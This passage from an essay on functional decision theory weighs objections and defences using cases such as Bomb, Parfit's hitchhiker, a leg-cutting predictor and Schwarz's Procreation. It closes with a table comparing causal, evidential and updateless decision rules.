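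MacAskill also objects to judging choices by the agent's earlier beliefs. Suppose she used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Her earlier beliefs favor avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that she should use her earlier beliefs to evaluate a policy, which can specify different choices depending on what she learns. Even before tasting them, she would have approved of the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like". Choosing by policy therefore usually leads to the same choice as updating on the evidence. The choices differ in cases like Bomb, where what she would do after an observation affects how likely she is to make that observation.

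Bentham's Bulldog offers a second example, in which the policy does the agent serious harm. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those she expects to cut off one of their own legs, for no benefit, thirty years later. Her predictions are right 99.9% of the time. If waking has value W to the agent and losing the leg does her harm L, a functional agent compares 0.999 × (W − L), the expected value of cutting off the leg, with 0.001 × W, the expected value of keeping it. She cuts it off unless L is more than about 99.9% of W. Demski's comparison with an unlucky gambler doesn't help here, because almost every functional agent who wakes up loses a leg. The defence has to be that she gives up the leg in exchange for waking, even though she has already been awake for thirty years when she cuts it off.

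The same reasoning looks more attractive in Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying of thirst in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. Causal and evidential agents would keep the money once in town, so a driver who predicts well leaves them in the desert. A functional agent would pay, so he rescues her. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, argues that such cases matter in practice because people constantly reveal what rules they follow. A reader objected that FDT wouldn't recommend paying an ordinary driver, who judges by facial expressions and doesn't run anything like the hitchhiker's algorithm.

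### Where the prior comes from

To judge a policy, the agent needs probabilities for situations she now knows she isn't in. Small changes in these probabilities can reverse FDT's advice. An example in the exchange under *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* starts with a small Newcomb problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000. In a second problem, a different predictor pays $1 billion to anyone who would take both boxes in the small one. If the agent gives the second problem a probability of more than about one in a million, she should take both boxes in the small problem. FDT's answer even to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on which other problems the agent might face and how likely each one is.

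This dependence makes FDT's advice in Bomb less alarming. Suppose that before seeing anything, the agent thought there was some small probability w that a bomb would be in Left whatever she was disposed to do, perhaps because the predictor was a fraud. Taking Left would then cost her about w × D, and taking Right would cost about $100. If D is $10 billion, she should take Right whenever w is above one in a hundred million. A reader of the 2025 post similarly argued that even a tiny doubt about the story makes Left too dangerous. No real agent could be confident enough in a predictor for FDT to advise her to burn. MacAskill's objection still stands, because it concerns what FDT recommends when the agent has no such doubt.

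### Left as a promise

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's advice but gives up the claim that taking Left is rational. It proposes that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. An agent who takes Left is then being loyal to her past self, though the result is terrible for her, and needn't believe that she is changing the past. The essay calls this commitment theory and treats it as separate from decision theory. In its view, the framing is useful but ultimately fails, because justifying the choice still requires a view about the past and about alternative realities.

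Under the proposal, Right is still the rational act, as the critics say. By causal standards, the commitment also helps only if the agent makes it before the forecast. According to a note in the essay, this doesn't matter yet because nobody has predicted people in enough detail. That may be true of the essay's readers, but an agent in Bomb* has already been predicted in such detail. A reader of the other 2026 post doubted that people can bind themselves at all, since someone who resolves today to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to do it.

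### Procreation

In Schwarz's own counterexample, which has no predictor, an agent is wondering whether to have children. She is sure that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to her, a life with children 6, and not existing 0. Suppose also that her father faced the same choice, that there is a 50% chance he followed FDT, and that he would have had her anyway if he didn't. If FDT returns "have children", she certainly exists and gets 6. If it returns "don't", she has a 50% chance of existing and expects 5. A functional agent therefore has children and is miserable. A causal agent knows that she already exists, compares 10 with 6, and has none.

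Schwarz thinks the problem arises because a functional agent supposes that FDT in general recommends an act, not just that she herself is disposed to do it. This supposition changes what everyone who follows FDT has done, including people who lived before her. The defence of Left as a good policy doesn't carry over to Procreation. In Bomb, an agent who could bind herself before the simulation ran would choose Left, because her own disposition determines whether there is a bomb. In Procreation, the agent didn't exist before her father chose, so she couldn't have bound herself then. An engineer who designed her after his choice would make her childless.

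One reader objected that if her father had children only because he was reasoning about his own father, and so on back, the first ancestor had no such reason and would have stayed childless, so the line would never have begun. Schwarz answered that he meant the connection to be only probable, and that he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which functional agents do better here. They do better only if we count the people who would never have been born.

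A functional theorist could also argue that, on a strict reading of FDT's formula, the agent's choice and her father's didn't depend on the same output. The formula refers to an output for particular beliefs, goals and observations, and her father surely differed from her in all of these. But the strict reading also removes her control over any program that resembles her without being an exact copy.

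### Cooperating with a twin and still taking Right

An agent can consistently cooperate with a twin whose choice she can't see and still refuse to burn, because the two verdicts concern separate questions, as noted in the essay on commitment. The first is what else changes in a hypothetical when her choice changes. The second is whether she evaluates her options using what she knows now or what she knew before she observed anything.

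| | Twin she can't see | Transparent box, full | Bomb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Defects | Takes both | Right |
| **EDT** | Cooperates | Takes both | Right |
| **FDT, but with observed facts fixed** | Cooperates | Takes both | Right |
| **Updateless CDT** | Defects | Takes one | Left |
| **Updateless EDT** | Cooperates | Takes one | Left |
| **FDT** | Cooperates | Takes one | Left |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the simplest rule that gives both verdicts, but an agent who follows it also pays the sender of the letter about termites. Adding the condition "Obs = x" to FDT's formula would have the same drawback, because once the letter has arrived, an output of "pay" would still imply that the house has no termites.

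The third rule in the table avoids this. The agent first updates on what she has seen, then varies the output of her function and everything that depends on it, except the facts she has observed. If she hasn't seen her twin's choice, it still varies with hers, so she cooperates. If she sees a bomb, it stays in the box in both hypotheticals, so she takes Right. If the letter arrives, the letter and the probability of termites stay the same whether she pays or refuses, so she refuses. The rule still needs FDT's graph, and someone would have to work out how it applies to partial observations, such as a blurred glimpse of a full box.

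Any rule that lets observations settle the matter in this way can make information harmful. An agent who follows the third rule expects $990,000 from Newcomb's problem if box B is opaque. If it is transparent, she expects only $11,000, because the predictor foresees that she would take both boxes on seeing the million. Before the forecast, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 to have box B covered. An evidential agent would pay the same, while a causal agent expects $11,000 either way. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as an advantage of FDT that its followers never have a reason to avoid information. A functional agent would pay nothing for the cover, since she expects $10 more when she can see into the box.
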